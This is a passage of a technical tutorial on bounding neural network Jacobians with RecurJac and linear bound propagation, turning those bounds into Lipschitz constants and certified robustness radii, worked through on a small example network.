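Such merging requires a fixed slope for every neuron it removes. Unstable neurons, unlike always-on ones, don't have a fixed slope. However, if we know the sign of the partial Jacobian entry at an unstable neuron, we also know which slope is the worst case and can treat that slope as fixed.

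### RecurJac step by step

Suppose RecurJac has already bounded every entry of Gₖ and of the partial Jacobians closer to the output. Gₖ₋₁[i] is the sum of Gₖ[r] · dᵣ · Wₖ[r, i] over the neurons r of layer k, and RecurJac computes an upper bound on it as follows.

1. **Split the sum.** One group contains the neurons for which the interval [L, U] of Gₖ[r] has zero strictly inside it. The sign of Gₖ[r] is then unknown. The other group contains the neurons with L ≥ 0 or U ≤ 0.
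2. **Use intervals where the sign is unknown.** Each term contributes the larger of wL and wU, multiplied by the largest slope that the neuron can have. The larger of the two products is never negative when the interval contains zero, so the largest slope is the worst case. This is what Fast-Lip does too.
3. **Fix the slope where the sign is known.** If Gₖ[r] and the weight Wₖ[r, i] have the same sign, the term is at most its value at the largest slope. If their signs differ, it is at most its value at the smallest. Write dᵣ* for the chosen slope.
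4. **Merge two weight matrices.** RecurJac does not replace Gₖ[r] by its limits in these terms. It writes Gₖ[r] as its own sum over the neurons q of layer k + 1 and collects everything that multiplies Gₖ₊₁[q] and the slope of q. This gives a single merged weight:

   M[q, i] = Σᵣ Wₖ₊₁[q, r] · dᵣ* · Wₖ[r, i], over the neurons r with known sign

5. **Recurse.** The remaining sum of Gₖ₊₁[q] · d_q · M[q, i] has the same form as the original one, with M in place of the weight matrix and layer k gone. RecurJac applies the same steps to this shallower network until only the last hidden layer is left, where the sign rule finishes the calculation. It then adds the interval contributions from all the levels.

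The lower limit uses the smaller product in step 2 and the opposite slope in step 3. It needs its own merged matrix, because a neuron that is on in the worst case for one limit may be off in the worst case for the other. Different outputs also need different merged matrices, since the signs in Gₖ depend on the output.

The procedure is sound because no replacement lowers the sum. In step 3, the true term never exceeds the term with the fixed slope, and step 4 only rewrites that term exactly. The bound holds even if no single input produces all the fixed slopes. Zhang and colleagues also point out that, where the sign is known, the merged bound improves on the worst-case interval for the same terms. The two can still be equal. If p and q in the small network above were unstable, computing the upper limit would set the slope of p to 1 and that of q to 0. Only d + 1 would remain, with nothing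 to cancel it, and both methods would give an upper limit of 2.

RecurJac's rules require slopes that are bounded and nonnegative, but not necessarily 0 or 1, so the algorithm also covers activation functions other than ReLU. A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope α for negative inputs, so an unstable neuron has a slope in [α, 1]. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. If its pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, its slope ranges from about 0.105 at 2 to 0.25 at 0. With smooth activations, the slope of almost every neuron is therefore somewhat uncertain, while a stable ReLU neuron has a known slope of 0 or 1.

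### RecurJac on the example

On a suitable part of the example's box, merging gives an exact answer where intervals do not. Let x₁ range from −0.1 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8. Both a₁ and a₂ are always on there, so CROWN again reduces the values entering c₁ and c₂ to 2x₁ and 2x₂. Only c₁ is unstable, so t = 1 and the partial Jacobian is:

```
∂f/∂a₁  =  s − 1     in  [−1, 0]
∂f/∂a₂  =  s + 1.75  in  [1.75, 2.75]
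```

∂f/∂x₂ is the first entry minus the second, and interval arithmetic bounds it by [−3.75, −1.75]. Because both entries have a known sign, RecurJac merges W₂ with the column (1, −1) of W₁. The merged weights from x₂ to c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 0, 2 and −1. The unstable neuron c₁ has weight 0, so it doesn't affect the result, which is −2 − 0.75 = −2.75. This is the exact value of ∂f/∂x₂ throughout this smaller box.

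Over the full box, RecurJac gives the same limits as Fast-Lip. The entry for a₁ lies in [−1, 1], so its sign is unknown and step 2 applies. The entry for a₂ is always positive, so RecurJac merges through a₂. The merged weights from x₁ are 1, −1 and 1, which give the sum s + t + 0.75 in [0.75, 2.75]. But a₂ is the only neuron with a known sign, so there is no second term to cancel against it. Adding the contributions of a₁ and a₂ gives [−0.25, 3.75] for ∂f/∂x₁ and [−3.75, 0.25] for ∂f/∂x₂, so RecurJac certifies neither sign.

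### Starting from the inputs instead

So far, both algorithms have started at the output and worked backwards. The Jacobian is a product of matrices, so they can also start at the inputs and work forwards. For RecurJac, this means applying the same five steps to the transposed product:

Jᵀ = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ ⋯ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙᵀ

The intermediate quantities are now the derivatives of each layer's pre-activations with respect to the inputs. They involve different slopes and can have known signs where the backward quantities do not. In the example, the values entering c₁, c₂ and c₃ have these derivatives with respect to x₁:

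```
c₁:  d + 1  in  [1, 2]
c₂:  d − 1  in  [−1, 0]
c₃:  1
```

All three signs are known. The upper limit on ∂f/∂x₁ = s(d + 1) − t(d − 1) + 0.75 comes from setting both s and t to 1. Merging the terms then cancels d and gives (d + 1) − (d − 1) + 0.75 = 2.75. Setting both to 0 gives the lower limit, 0.75. The forward version of RecurJac finds this exact range. Forward Fast-Lip uses the known signs for the lower limit but does not cancel d in the upper limit.

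| Method, over the full box | ∂f/∂x₁ | ∂f/∂x₂ | Signs certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-Lip, backward | [−0.25, 3.75] | [−3.75, 0.25] | neither |
| RecurJac, backward | [−0.25, 3.75] | [−3.75, 0.25] | neither |
| Fast-Lip, forward | [0.75, 3.75] | [−3.75, −0.75] | both |
| RecurJac, forward | [0.75, 2.75] | [−2.75, −0.75] | both |
| True range | [0.75, 2.75] | [−2.75, −0.75] | |

The advantage is usually smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues found that the forward version typically gives slightly tighter bounds than the backward one. They had expected it to do better near the inputs, because CROWN's pre-activation bounds are tightest in the first layers and the forward version starts with the slopes that are known most precisely.

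### Running times

Whether RecurJac works backward or forward greatly affects the amount of computation. It has to run separately for each row of partial derivatives, and the backward version has one row per output, while the forward version has one per input. An image classifier may have ten outputs but thousands of inputs, so the backward version needs far fewer runs. Weng and colleagues recommend working from the output for the same reason.

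The recursion itself adds less computation. Fast-Lip passes through the layers once, whereas RecurJac goes back through the later layers every time it bounds a new one. Zhang and colleagues say this multiplies the computation by at most H, the number of layers. That holds only if each recursive call computes just the upper or lower bound that the caller needs. If every call computed both, the number of calls would double at each level.

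The experiment measured how long each method took to compute one local Lipschitz constant on a single processor core. It used a ten-layer network for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The network's hidden layers narrow from 2,048 neurons to 128.

| Method | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| Fast-Lip | 2.4 seconds |
| RecurJac, backward | 10.5 seconds |
| RecurJac, forward from the inputs (F0) | 1 hour |
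| RecurJac, forward from the first hidden layer (F1) | 5 hours |

The fastest method appears as "FastLin" in the sentence that reports these times, but it is apparently Fast-Lip, which the experiment compares with RecurJac. The backward version took about 4.4 times as long, well below the limit of ten for a ten-layer network.

F0, the forward version described above, stores a derivative for every pair of neuron and input, which takes a lot of memory when the inputs are pixels. F1 starts its intermediate bounds after the first layer, so it stores one value for every pair of neuron and first-layer neuron. This saves memory when the first layer is narrower than the input, as it is here, but F1 took five times as long as F0. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

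The forward version, F0, took over 300 times as long as the backward version, so the RecurJac paper favors the backward version for networks with far more inputs than outputs. For a network with only a few inputs, such as the example, the forward version needs few rows and its tighter bounds take little computation.

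## Bounding the Jacobian with linear relaxations

When RecurJac cannot determine the sign of a partial Jacobian entry, it uses intervals, which discard how that entry depends on the slopes in later layers. CROWN avoids the same loss for neuron values by enclosing each ReLU between two lines instead of two constants. Shi and colleagues apply this idea to the Jacobian. They add the chain rule to the network's computation graph, so that the graph also computes the Jacobian, and then bound the Jacobian by backward substitution.

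### The gradient graph

The gradient graph consists of the original network and the chain-rule steps of backpropagation. These steps compute the partial Jacobians with the recurrence Gₖ₋₁ = Gₖ Dₖ Wₖ, starting from the output weights Wₙ and ending at the Jacobian. The slopes in Dₖ depend on the pre-activations zₖ, so an edge runs from each zₖ in the original network to the step that uses Dₖ.

For the example network, the added part computes the following rows. As before, d, s and t are the slopes of a₁, c₁ and c₂, and the other two neurons are always on.

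```
output weights             (1, −1, 0.75)
times slopes of layer 2    (s, −t, 0.75)
times W₂                   (s − t,  s + t + 0.75)
times slopes of layer 1    (d(s − t),  s + t + 0.75)
times W₁                   (d(s − t) + s + t + 0.75,  d(s − t) − s − t − 0.75)
```

The graph has no cycles, so the general form of bound propagation applies to it. The work has to follow a certain order:

1. CROWN bounds the pre-activations of the original network, which determines whether each slope is 0, 1 or unknown.
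2. Backward substitution bounds the entries of each partial Jacobian, beginning with the layer nearest the output. The relaxation at a neuron needs these limits, just as the chord of a ReLU needs limits on its pre-activation.
3. A last substitution bounds the Jacobian itself.

In the added part, substitution starts at the Jacobian and ends at Wₙ. It moves through the layers from first to last because it reverses the order of the chain rule. Since Wₙ is known, the result is a number, and CROWN's final step of maximising a linear function over the input box is unnecessary. The inputs affect the result only through the slope ranges, which amounts to letting each unknown slope vary independently of the input.

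Most steps in the added part need no approximation. Multiplying by a weight matrix is linear, and multiplying by the slope of a stable neuron either keeps an entry or sets it to zero. The one new nonlinearity occurs at unstable neurons, where both the slope and the entry it multiplies are unknown. (If the target is a norm of the Jacobian instead of a single entry, the absolute values need a relaxation too.)

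### The product of a slope and a gradient

Write g for the partial Jacobian entry at an unstable neuron and d for the neuron's slope. We know that g lies in [L, U] and d in [0, 1]. If we fix g and raise d from 0 to 1, the product moves from 0 to g. It therefore satisfies:

min(g, 0) ≤ d·g ≤ max(g, 0)

Both limits are exact for each value of g, because the product reaches them at d = 0 and d = 1. The upper limit is relu(g), and the lower limit is −relu(−g), a ReLU flipped horizontally and vertically.

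Shi and colleagues use this to build the product from parts a verifier already has. At each unstable neuron, they insert two ReLU nodes that take g as input, one for each limit. At a stable neuron, the bounds pass directly to g.

If the sign of g is known, both limits are already linear. For L ≥ 0, the product lies between 0 and g, and for U ≤ 0 it lies between g and 0. If L < 0 < U, each limit has a kink at zero and needs a straight line to replace it. The upper limit is convex, so it lies below the chord that joins its endpoints (L, 0) and (U, U). The lower limit is concave, so it lies above the chord from (L, L) to (U, 0). These two chords enclose the product:

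```
d·g  ≤    U/(U − L) · (g − L)
d·g  ≥  −L/(U − L) · (g − U)
```

In a plot of d·g against g, the possible pairs fill two triangles that touch at the origin, one to the left and below it and one to the right and above it. The interval bounds L and U enclose the triangles in a square of area (U − L)². The chords cut off two corners and leave a trapezoid of area (U − L)²/2, which is always half the area of the square. For L = −1 and U = 1, the triangles have a total area of 1, the trapezoid 2 and the square 4.

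The chords also make the relaxation continuous. Suppose that U = 2 and L = −0.1, so that g is almost certainly positive. The upper chord is then about 0.95g + 0.10 and the lower one about 0.05g − 0.10, which is close to the range from 0 to g when L = 0. Interval bounds change abruptly as soon as L drops below zero. The upper limit becomes the constant 2 instead of g, and any cancellation that depended on g is lost. In RecurJac, a tiny error in an earlier bound can cause this change.

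### Why these are the best lines

Shi and colleagues prove that the two chords are the tightest linear bounds for given L and U when the slope may take any value in [0, 1]. At every g between L and U, any other valid upper line lies strictly above the upper chord, and any other valid lower line lies strictly below the lower chord.

The reason is easiest to see at the two ends of the interval. A valid lower line must stay at or below d·g for every slope:

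- At g = L, the slope could be 1, so the line can be no higher than L.
- At g = U, the slope could be 0, so the line can be no higher than 0.

The lower chord has exactly these values at the two ends. Any other valid line is lower at one end or both and higher at neither, so it is lower everywhere in between. The argument for the upper chord uses the opposite slopes, which require a valid upper line to be at least 0 at g = L and at least U at g = U.

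An ordinary unstable ReLU has no single best lower line, so alpha-CROWN has to optimise the slope of that line. The gradient graph needs only an upper line for relu(g) and a lower line for −relu(−g), and the chord is the best line for each. The relaxation therefore has a closed form, with no slope to optimise.

The theorem covers one neuron at a time and only lines in g. The final Jacobian bounds may still not be optimal, because L and U may be loose and the chords at different neurons may rely on worst cases that cannot all occur at once.

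A standard relaxation for products does not automatically lead to the same lines. Li and colleagues describe the McCormick envelope, which encloses the product of any two bounded variables between two planes from below and two from above. For d·g, the upper planes are:

```
d·g  ≤  U·d
d·g  ≤  g + L·d − L
```

Both planes contain d, which we know only to be between 0 and 1. Using the first plane alone with the worst d gives the constant U, which is the interval bound. Using the second alone with the worst d gives g − L, which is too high by −L when g = U. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound. Weighting the first plane by −L/(U − L) and the second by U/(U − L) cancels d, leaving the upper chord. The two lower planes combine into the lower chord in the same way.

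A verifier that treats the slope as another variable and picks one plane therefore gives bounds little tighter than interval bounds. Shi and colleagues similarly find that an earlier relaxation for products gives bounds about as loose as RecurJac's.

### The example with linear bounds

Over the full box of the example, the entry that multiplies the slope of a₁ is g = s − t, which lies in [−1, 1]. The chords for this interval are:

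0.5(s − t) − 0.5 ≤ d(s − t) ≤ 0.5(s − t) + 0.5

The other neuron of the first layer, a₂, is always on and needs no relaxation. Substituting the chords into the formulas for the two derivatives gives:

```
∂f/∂x₁  ≤  0.5(s − t) + 0.5 + s + t + 0.75  =   1.5s + 0.5t + 1.25  ≤   3.25
∂f/∂x₁  ≥  0.5(s − t) − 0.5 + s + t + 0.75  =   1.5s + 0.5t + 0.25  ≥   0.25

∂f/∂x₂  ≤  0.5(s − t) + 0.5 − s − t − 0.75  =  −0.5s − 1.5t − 0.25  ≤  −0.25
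∂f/∂x₂  ≥  0.5(s − t) − 0.5 − s − t − 0.75  =  −0.5s − 1.5t − 1.25  ≥  −3.25
```

Both signs are now certified, so f increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂ throughout the box. Backward RecurJac could not certify either sign, although it starts from the same pre-activation bounds and follows the same order.

The lower limit for ∂f/∂x₁ improves because both paths now use the same t. RecurJac's limit uses t = 1 on the path through a₁ and t = 0 on the path through a₂. The lower chord still contains t, with coefficient −0.5. Substitution adds the coefficient 1 from the other path, for a total of 0.5, so the whole sum is smallest at t = 0.

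| Method, over the full box | ∂f/∂x₁ | ∂f/∂x₂ | Signs certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RecurJac, backward | [−0.25, 3.75] | [−3.75, 0.25] | neither |
| Linear relaxation, backward | [0.25, 3.25] | [−3.25, −0.25] | both |
| RecurJac, forward | [0.75, 2.75] | [−2.75, −0.75] | both |
| True range | [0.75, 2.75] | [−2.75, −0.75] | |

The linear bounds are still 0.5 too wide at each end. The upper limit of 3.25 occurs at s = t = 1, where the product d(s − t) is zero but the upper chord equals 0.5. The lower limit occurs at s = t = 0, where the product is also zero but the lower chord equals −0.5.

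In the forward direction, chords would give the same exact range as RecurJac, because all the signs are known and no product would need a chord. So the choice of relaxation and the choice of direction are separate. The gradient graph follows the order of backpropagation, and the example has an unknown sign in that direction.

### RecurJac as a special case

Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is the same kind of bound propagation with a weaker relaxation. Its steps correspond to operations on the gradient graph:

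| Step in RecurJac | Operation in bound propagation |
| --- | --- |
| Fix the worst-case slope where the sign is known | Choose between the lines 0 and g by the sign of the coefficient |
| Merge two weight matrices | Substitute through a linear layer |
| Recurse on the shallower network | Continue the substitution towards Wₙ |
| Use an interval where the sign is unknown | Replace both chords by constants |

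In the first row, choosing the line g sets the slope to 1, and choosing the line 0 sets it to 0.

In the last row, the constants for an unstable neuron are L and U. Shi and colleagues prove by induction that the two methods give identical limits if these constants replace the chords and both methods start with the same slope ranges. At the last hidden layer, the partial Jacobian is Wₙ, so every sign is known and both methods reduce to the sign rule. If the limits agree for all layers nearer the output, both methods split the next sum into the same groups and bound each group in the same way.

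The proof also shows a less obvious weakness of RecurJac. When the sign of g is unknown, RecurJac uses the interval [L, U] even at an always-on neuron, where the slope is 1 and the product is just g. Linear bound propagation keeps g and continues.

A small change to the earlier network with neurons p and q shows the effect. Both are still always on, with weights 1 and 1 from p to the second hidden layer and 1 and 0.5 from q. Now let both neurons of the second hidden layer be unstable, with slopes s and t, and let the output be the first minus the second. Then ∂f/∂p = s − t and ∂f/∂q = s − 0.5t, and neither has a known sign. The input x again enters p with weight 1 and q with weight −1:

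```
exact:          ∂f/∂x  =  (s − t) − (s − 0.5t)  =  −0.5t    in  [−0.5, 0]
RecurJac:       ∂f/∂x  in  [−1, 1] − [−0.5, 1]              =   [−2, 1.5]
linear bounds:  merged weights 0 and 0.5, so −0.5t          in  [−0.5, 0]
```

The linear method gives the exact range here without using a chord, because it keeps g at a neuron whose slope is known.

For the same slope ranges, linear bounds on a Jacobian entry are never wider than RecurJac's, because both chords stay between L and U over the whole interval. This may not hold if the two programs compute their pre-activation bounds differently. On one small two-layer network, RecurJac's own program gave a local Lipschitz bound of 15.45, compared with 16.00 for the linear method. This result is an exception in Shi and colleagues' experiments. They do not explain it, but different pre-activation bounds could account for it.

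The comparison is cleaner for their larger convolutional networks because they ran both relaxations in the same software. The linear relaxation made the local Lipschitz bounds about 4 times smaller on a four-layer network for the CIFAR photographs and 12 times smaller on a six-layer one. On TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs and more classes, the factors were about 5 and 28. Some of this gain may come from the norm, where RecurJac also uses a constant. Still, the gain was much greater for the deeper network on both datasets, as expected if the interval losses compound from layer to layer.

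The graph formulation also affects running time. RecurJac's program accepts only fully connected layers, so a convolution has to be written out as a large matrix, while bound propagation can work with the convolution directly. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, RecurJac took an average of 115 seconds per image and the linear method took 8. On a small fully connected network for the same digits, RecurJac was faster, taking 0.2 seconds compared with 5 for the linear method.

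### Jacobian support in alpha,beta-CROWN

The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN builds the gradient graph automatically, as Li and colleagues explain in their May 2026 tutorial. It starts at the output of the user's computation graph and works backwards, attaching to each operator a gradient node that applies the operator's local derivative.

In the user's code, all of this appears as a single operator, JacobianOP, which takes an output and an input and returns the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Later operations can use the result like any other value. For instance, the dot product of a gradient and a fixed vector gives the rate of change in that direction. The verifier can bound this rate directly, which can give a tighter bound than bounding each entry of the gradient and combining the intervals afterwards.

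The operator belongs to the auto_LiRPA library. For the example network, a PyTorch module that returns the gradient could look like this:

```
from auto_LiRPA.jacobian import JacobianOP

class ExampleGradient(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, network):
        super().__init__()
        self.network = network

    def forward(self, x):
        x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
        f = self.network(x)
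        return JacobianOP.apply(f, x).squeeze(1)
```

The user has to supply three things:

- **The module.** It must return exactly one tensor, so a user who wants to bound both the output and its gradient has to concatenate them. Every input needs a leading batch dimension, which the module must leave unchanged. The operations must be ones that the verifier supports.
- **Variables.** Symbolic input and output variables must match the module's dimensions. In the example, there are two inputs and two outputs, one for each partial derivative.
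- **Constraints.** The input region is a box, given by a lower and an upper limit for each input. To ask whether a property holds, the user also writes it as inequalities on the outputs, such as a first output greater than zero.

The solver can then run in two modes relevant to Jacobian certificates. In verification mode, it reports the stated property as "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". In bound mode, it returns lower and upper bounds on each output and needs no output constraints. By default, it keeps splitting the input box to tighten these bounds until a 360-second timeout. Setting the maximum number of iterations to 1 disables splitting and returns the bounds from a single pass.

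Li and colleagues do not specify which relaxation the operator uses for the product of a ReLU slope and a gradient. Running the example with splitting turned off is a simple way to check. The bounds on ∂f/∂x₁ over the full box should then be [0.25, 3.25] if the operator uses chords and [−0.25, 3.75] if it uses constants. With splitting on, the difference would be harder to see because smaller boxes leave fewer neurons unstable.

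*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) gives another way to bound gradients linearly. It starts with linear bounds on the final layer's Jacobian and combines them with those of each earlier layer in turn. It relaxes both the activation function's derivative and the products of Jacobian terms, because standard linear bound propagation handles neither.

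The chord construction extends beyond ReLU. If a neuron's slope d lies in a known range [l, u] with l ≥ 0, the product d·g lies between the smaller and the larger of l·g and u·g. These limits have the shape of a leaky ReLU, and chords enclose them as before. For smooth activations, a verifier can also relax the derivative as a function of the pre-activation. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives such relaxations directly for tanh and the sigmoid because composing the library's existing relaxations gave bounds that were too loose.

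## From Jacobian bounds to Lipschitz constants and robustness radii

The sign of one Jacobian entry is enough to prove monotonicity, but the local Lipschitz constant depends on all the entries together. To bound it, a method has to turn bounds on the entries into a bound on a matrix norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, the matrix norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so a method can bound each row separately and take the maximum.

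### Adding up the worst cases

The simplest approach replaces each Jacobian entry with its largest possible absolute value, max(|L|, |U|) for an entry in [L, U]. Zhang and colleagues collect these values in a matrix M and show that the norm of M bounds the norm of every Jacobian in the region, for any ℓp norm. This is sound because replacing a matrix's entries with their absolute values, and then increasing them, never lowers its ℓp norm.

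Over the full box of the example, backward RecurJac bounds each derivative by 3.75 in absolute value, and these sum to a Lipschitz bound of 7.5. The linear relaxation bounds each by 3.25, which gives 6.5. The true Lipschitz constant is 5.5.

The linear bound is too high because it takes the worst case for each entry separately. Both derivatives contain the product d(s − t). The upper limit on ∂f/∂x₁ uses 0.5 for this product, while the lower limit on ∂f/∂x₂ uses −0.5. The product cannot take both values at once, and this inconsistency accounts for the whole excess of 1. Exact limits on the entries would not always help, since different entries may reach their limits at different slopes, as ∂f/∂a₁ and ∂f/∂a₂ do.

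### Propagating the norm itself

Shi and colleagues avoid this loss by making the norm the last node of the gradient graph and starting the backward substitution there. The only new nonlinearity is the absolute value. It is convex, so it lies below the chord that joins its endpoints:

```
|g|  ≤  (|U| − |L|)/(U − L) · (g − L) + |L|
```

An upper bound on the norm requires only the upper line for |g|, which is the chord between the endpoints L and U. If the sign of g is known, the chord is g or −g, and the relaxation is exact. If L < 0 < U, the chord slopes upwards towards the endpoint further from zero. For L = −1 and U = 1.5, its slope is 0.2. Shi and colleagues give 1/3 in the caption of their illustration, which contradicts their formula. Using the matrix M amounts to replacing the chord with the constant 1.5, which is looser everywhere except at g = U.

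In the example, the linear limits already show that ∂f/∂x₁ is positive and ∂f/∂x₂ is negative, so the norm is their difference:

```
|∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂|  =  ∂f/∂x₁ − ∂f/∂x₂
                     =  2(s + t + 0.75)
                     ≤  5.5
```

The product d(s − t) cancels, so it needs no bound. The result is exact because the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (2.75, −2.75).

The chord also helps when the signs are unknown. For the intervals [−0.25, 3.75] and [−3.75, 0.25], the chords have slopes 0.875 and −0.875 and intercepts that sum to about 0.94. The bound is then 0.875 · 5.5 + 0.94 ≈ 5.75.

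| Bound on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant over the full box | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Interval entries, worst cases added | 7.5 |
| Linear entries, worst cases added | 6.5 |
| Interval entries, chords for the absolute values | 5.75 |
| Linear entries, chords for the absolute values | 5.5 |
| True constant | 5.5 |

RecurJac treats entries of known sign similarly, adding the positive entries of a row and subtracting the negative ones. This signed sum is itself a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when the inputs with positive entries rise and those with negative entries fall, all at the same speed. RecurJac therefore combines the matching columns of W₁ into one column and runs its recursion once more on that column. Entries of unknown sign still contribute max(|L|, |U|). If both signs were known in the example, the combined column would be (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), and the bound would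 be 5.5. But backward RecurJac cannot determine either sign over the full box, so its bound remains 7.5.

### Margin divided by slope

A Lipschitz constant gives a robustness radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change a classifier's decision. A classifier typically has one output per class and picks the class c with the largest output. The margin of c over another class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the decision can change only if one of these margins falls to zero.

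Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, work out how large a perturbation this takes. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the change in the margin is the integral of its directional derivative. By Hölder's inequality, this derivative is at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of the margin's gradient. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values used above. If Lⱼ bounds this norm everywhere within distance R of x, no perturbation smaller than the following radius changes the decision:

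```
r  =  min( R,  minⱼ (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / Lⱼ )
```

The radius cannot exceed R because Lⱼ does not apply to points further away. A larger R raises this cap but may bring steeper pieces of the network into the region, so the best R must be found by search. Hein and Andriushchenko prove the result for continuously differentiable classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, proves it assuming only Lipschitz continuity, which ReLU networks satisfy.

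Lⱼ is a bound for the difference between outputs c and j. To compute it, a verifier can subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row c and treat the result as a network with one output. The sum of the two outputs' own constants is also valid, and *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) gives it as the standard form. The sum is looser when both outputs rise together, because the margin then barely changes. On networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds on the difference were up to 8 times smaller than bounds built from each output's global constant.

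Many papers use a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole network. In the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size ε changes each output by at most Lε, so the margin between two outputs can shrink by up to 2Lε. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) therefore gives the radius as the margin divided by 2L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still calls a radius of this form the standard certificate.

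The constant factor matters for soundness. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) states the ℓ∞ condition as a margin above Lε/2, which makes the radius four times too large. A classifier with outputs x and −x is a counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its margin at x = 1 is 2, so the stated condition certifies a radius of 4, but the two outputs are equal at x = 0, only a distance of 1 away.

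### Integrating over growing balls

The proof by Hein and Andriushchenko passes through a sharper expression, the integral of the slope along the path, before it replaces the slope by its maximum. Zhang and colleagues keep part of that integral. A point at distance t from the centre s lies in the ball of radius t, so the slope there is at most L(t), the Lipschitz constant of that smaller ball. This gives:

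```
‖f(x) − f(s)‖  ≤  ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt  ≤  L(R) · R      for ‖x − s‖ ≤ R
```

Dividing [0, R] into equal steps and using the constant of the outer ball for each step gives an upper bound on the integral. The bound is sound because L(t) never decreases as the ball grows. Each step requires a separate Jacobian bound.

For example, suppose f is the margin between two classes and the input is (−0.1, 0.5), where f = 0.8. Up to a distance of 0.1, all neurons are stable and the gradient is (0.75, −2.75), so L = 3.5. Larger balls include points with x₁ > 0, where c₁ turns on, and L rises to 5.5. Using 5.5 as a single constant gives a radius of 0.8/5.5 = 0.145. With the integral, the margin falls by at most 0.35 over the first 0.1, and the remaining 0.45 allows another 0.45/5.5 = 0.082, so the radius is 0.182.

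The true radius is 0.229. We can also prove this from the Jacobian bounds by using their signs instead of their norm. Since f increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂ throughout the full box, its minimum over any smaller box is at the corner with the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂. At distance t, f equals 0.8 − 3.5t at that corner.

### RecurJac's certified radii

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used the integral with 30 steps to certify classifiers of handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from images perturbed by up to 0.3 per pixel. For each image, they certified the decision against three alternatives: the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class. These are the average ℓ∞ radii over 100 images:

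| Network | Training | Method | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 layers | ordinary | Fast-Lip | 0.01802 | 0.02374 | 0.02720 |
| 3 layers | ordinary | RecurJac | 0.02256 | 0.02870 | 0.03205 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | Fast-Lip | 0.09639 | 0.11753 | 0.14067 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | RecurJac | 0.11573 | 0.13753 | 0.16153 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | Fast-Lip | 0.01602 | 0.01882 | 0.02018 |
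| 4 layers | ordinary | RecurJac | 0.02104 | 0.02399 | 0.02519 |
| 4 layers | adversarial | Fast-Lip | 0.04232 | 0.05267 | 0.06417 |
| 4 layers | adversarial | RecurJac | 0.07350 | 0.08603 | 0.09863 |

RecurJac's radii are 15 to 25% larger than Fast-Lip's on the three-layer networks. On the four-layer networks, they are 25 to 31% larger after ordinary training and 54 to 74% larger after adversarial training.

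Adversarial training raised RecurJac's radii about fivefold on three-layer networks and by a factor of 3.5 to 3.9 on four-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence works. But the radii are lower bounds, so part of the increase could come from the trained networks being easier to bound. For the same reason, a certified radius of 0.116 does not show that the network fails at 0.3. The experiment compares only methods that compute the radius from a Lipschitz constant, so it gives no evidence that this is the best way to certify one.

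### Bounding the margin directly

A verifier can use CROWN to compute a lower bound on the margin directly, without bounding the gradient. If this bound is positive over a ball, the decision cannot change there. For the input (−0.1, 0.5), CROWN's lower bound on f stays positive up to a radius of 0.222.

| Method | Certified radius at (−0.1, 0.5) |
| --- | --- |
| Margin divided by one Lipschitz constant | 0.145 |
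| Integral over growing balls | 0.182 |
| CROWN on the margin | 0.222 |
| True radius | 0.229 |

CROWN does better here because a norm does not include direction. The steep piece is at x₁ > 0, but lowering f means decreasing x₁, which moves away from that piece. The Lipschitz constant still includes the steep slope. CROWN's lower bound replaces c₁ with the line 0, so the steep slope does not affect it.

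Direct bounds also loosen less than Jacobian bounds when a neuron becomes unstable. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between −0.01 and 2, the chord is at most 0.01 above the ReLU, so the error in the neuron's value is tiny. But the ReLU's slope could be anything from 0 to 1, just as if the limits were −2 and 2. A region with many neurons that barely cross zero can therefore have tight output bounds and loose Jacobian bounds.

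Bounding the margin directly is thus usually the better choice for a robustness radius around one input, although Fast-Lip gave larger radii on the two-layer network. Neither method can guarantee a radius close to the true one when perturbations are measured by the sum of their absolute changes. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one in this case, where n is the number of neurons.

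The Lipschitz constant is more useful when a certificate must cover every pair of points in a region, or when one constant must apply to many inputs. It can also guide training, and Shi and colleagues note that methods that train for small Lipschitz constants are competitive with those that train on direct output bounds.

### Why the Euclidean norm is harder

In the ℓ∞ norm, the sum of absolute values in each row is linear in the entries once their signs are known, so taking the norm adds no further error. Products with unknown slopes may still need chords earlier in the computation, so the final bound can exceed the true constant. The Euclidean norm of a gradient is the square root of a sum of squares, and each square is nonlinear even when the sign of its entry is known.

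In the example, the largest Euclidean gradient norm over the full box is 2.75√2 = 3.89. Combining the worst cases of the linear entries gives 3.25√2 = 4.60, which is 18% too high. The excess is also 18% in the ℓ∞ norm, where propagating the norm removes all of it. A square also lies below its chord, g² ≤ (L + U)g − LU, so the same method can be applied to the sum of squares, but the resulting bound of 4.20 is still 8% too high.

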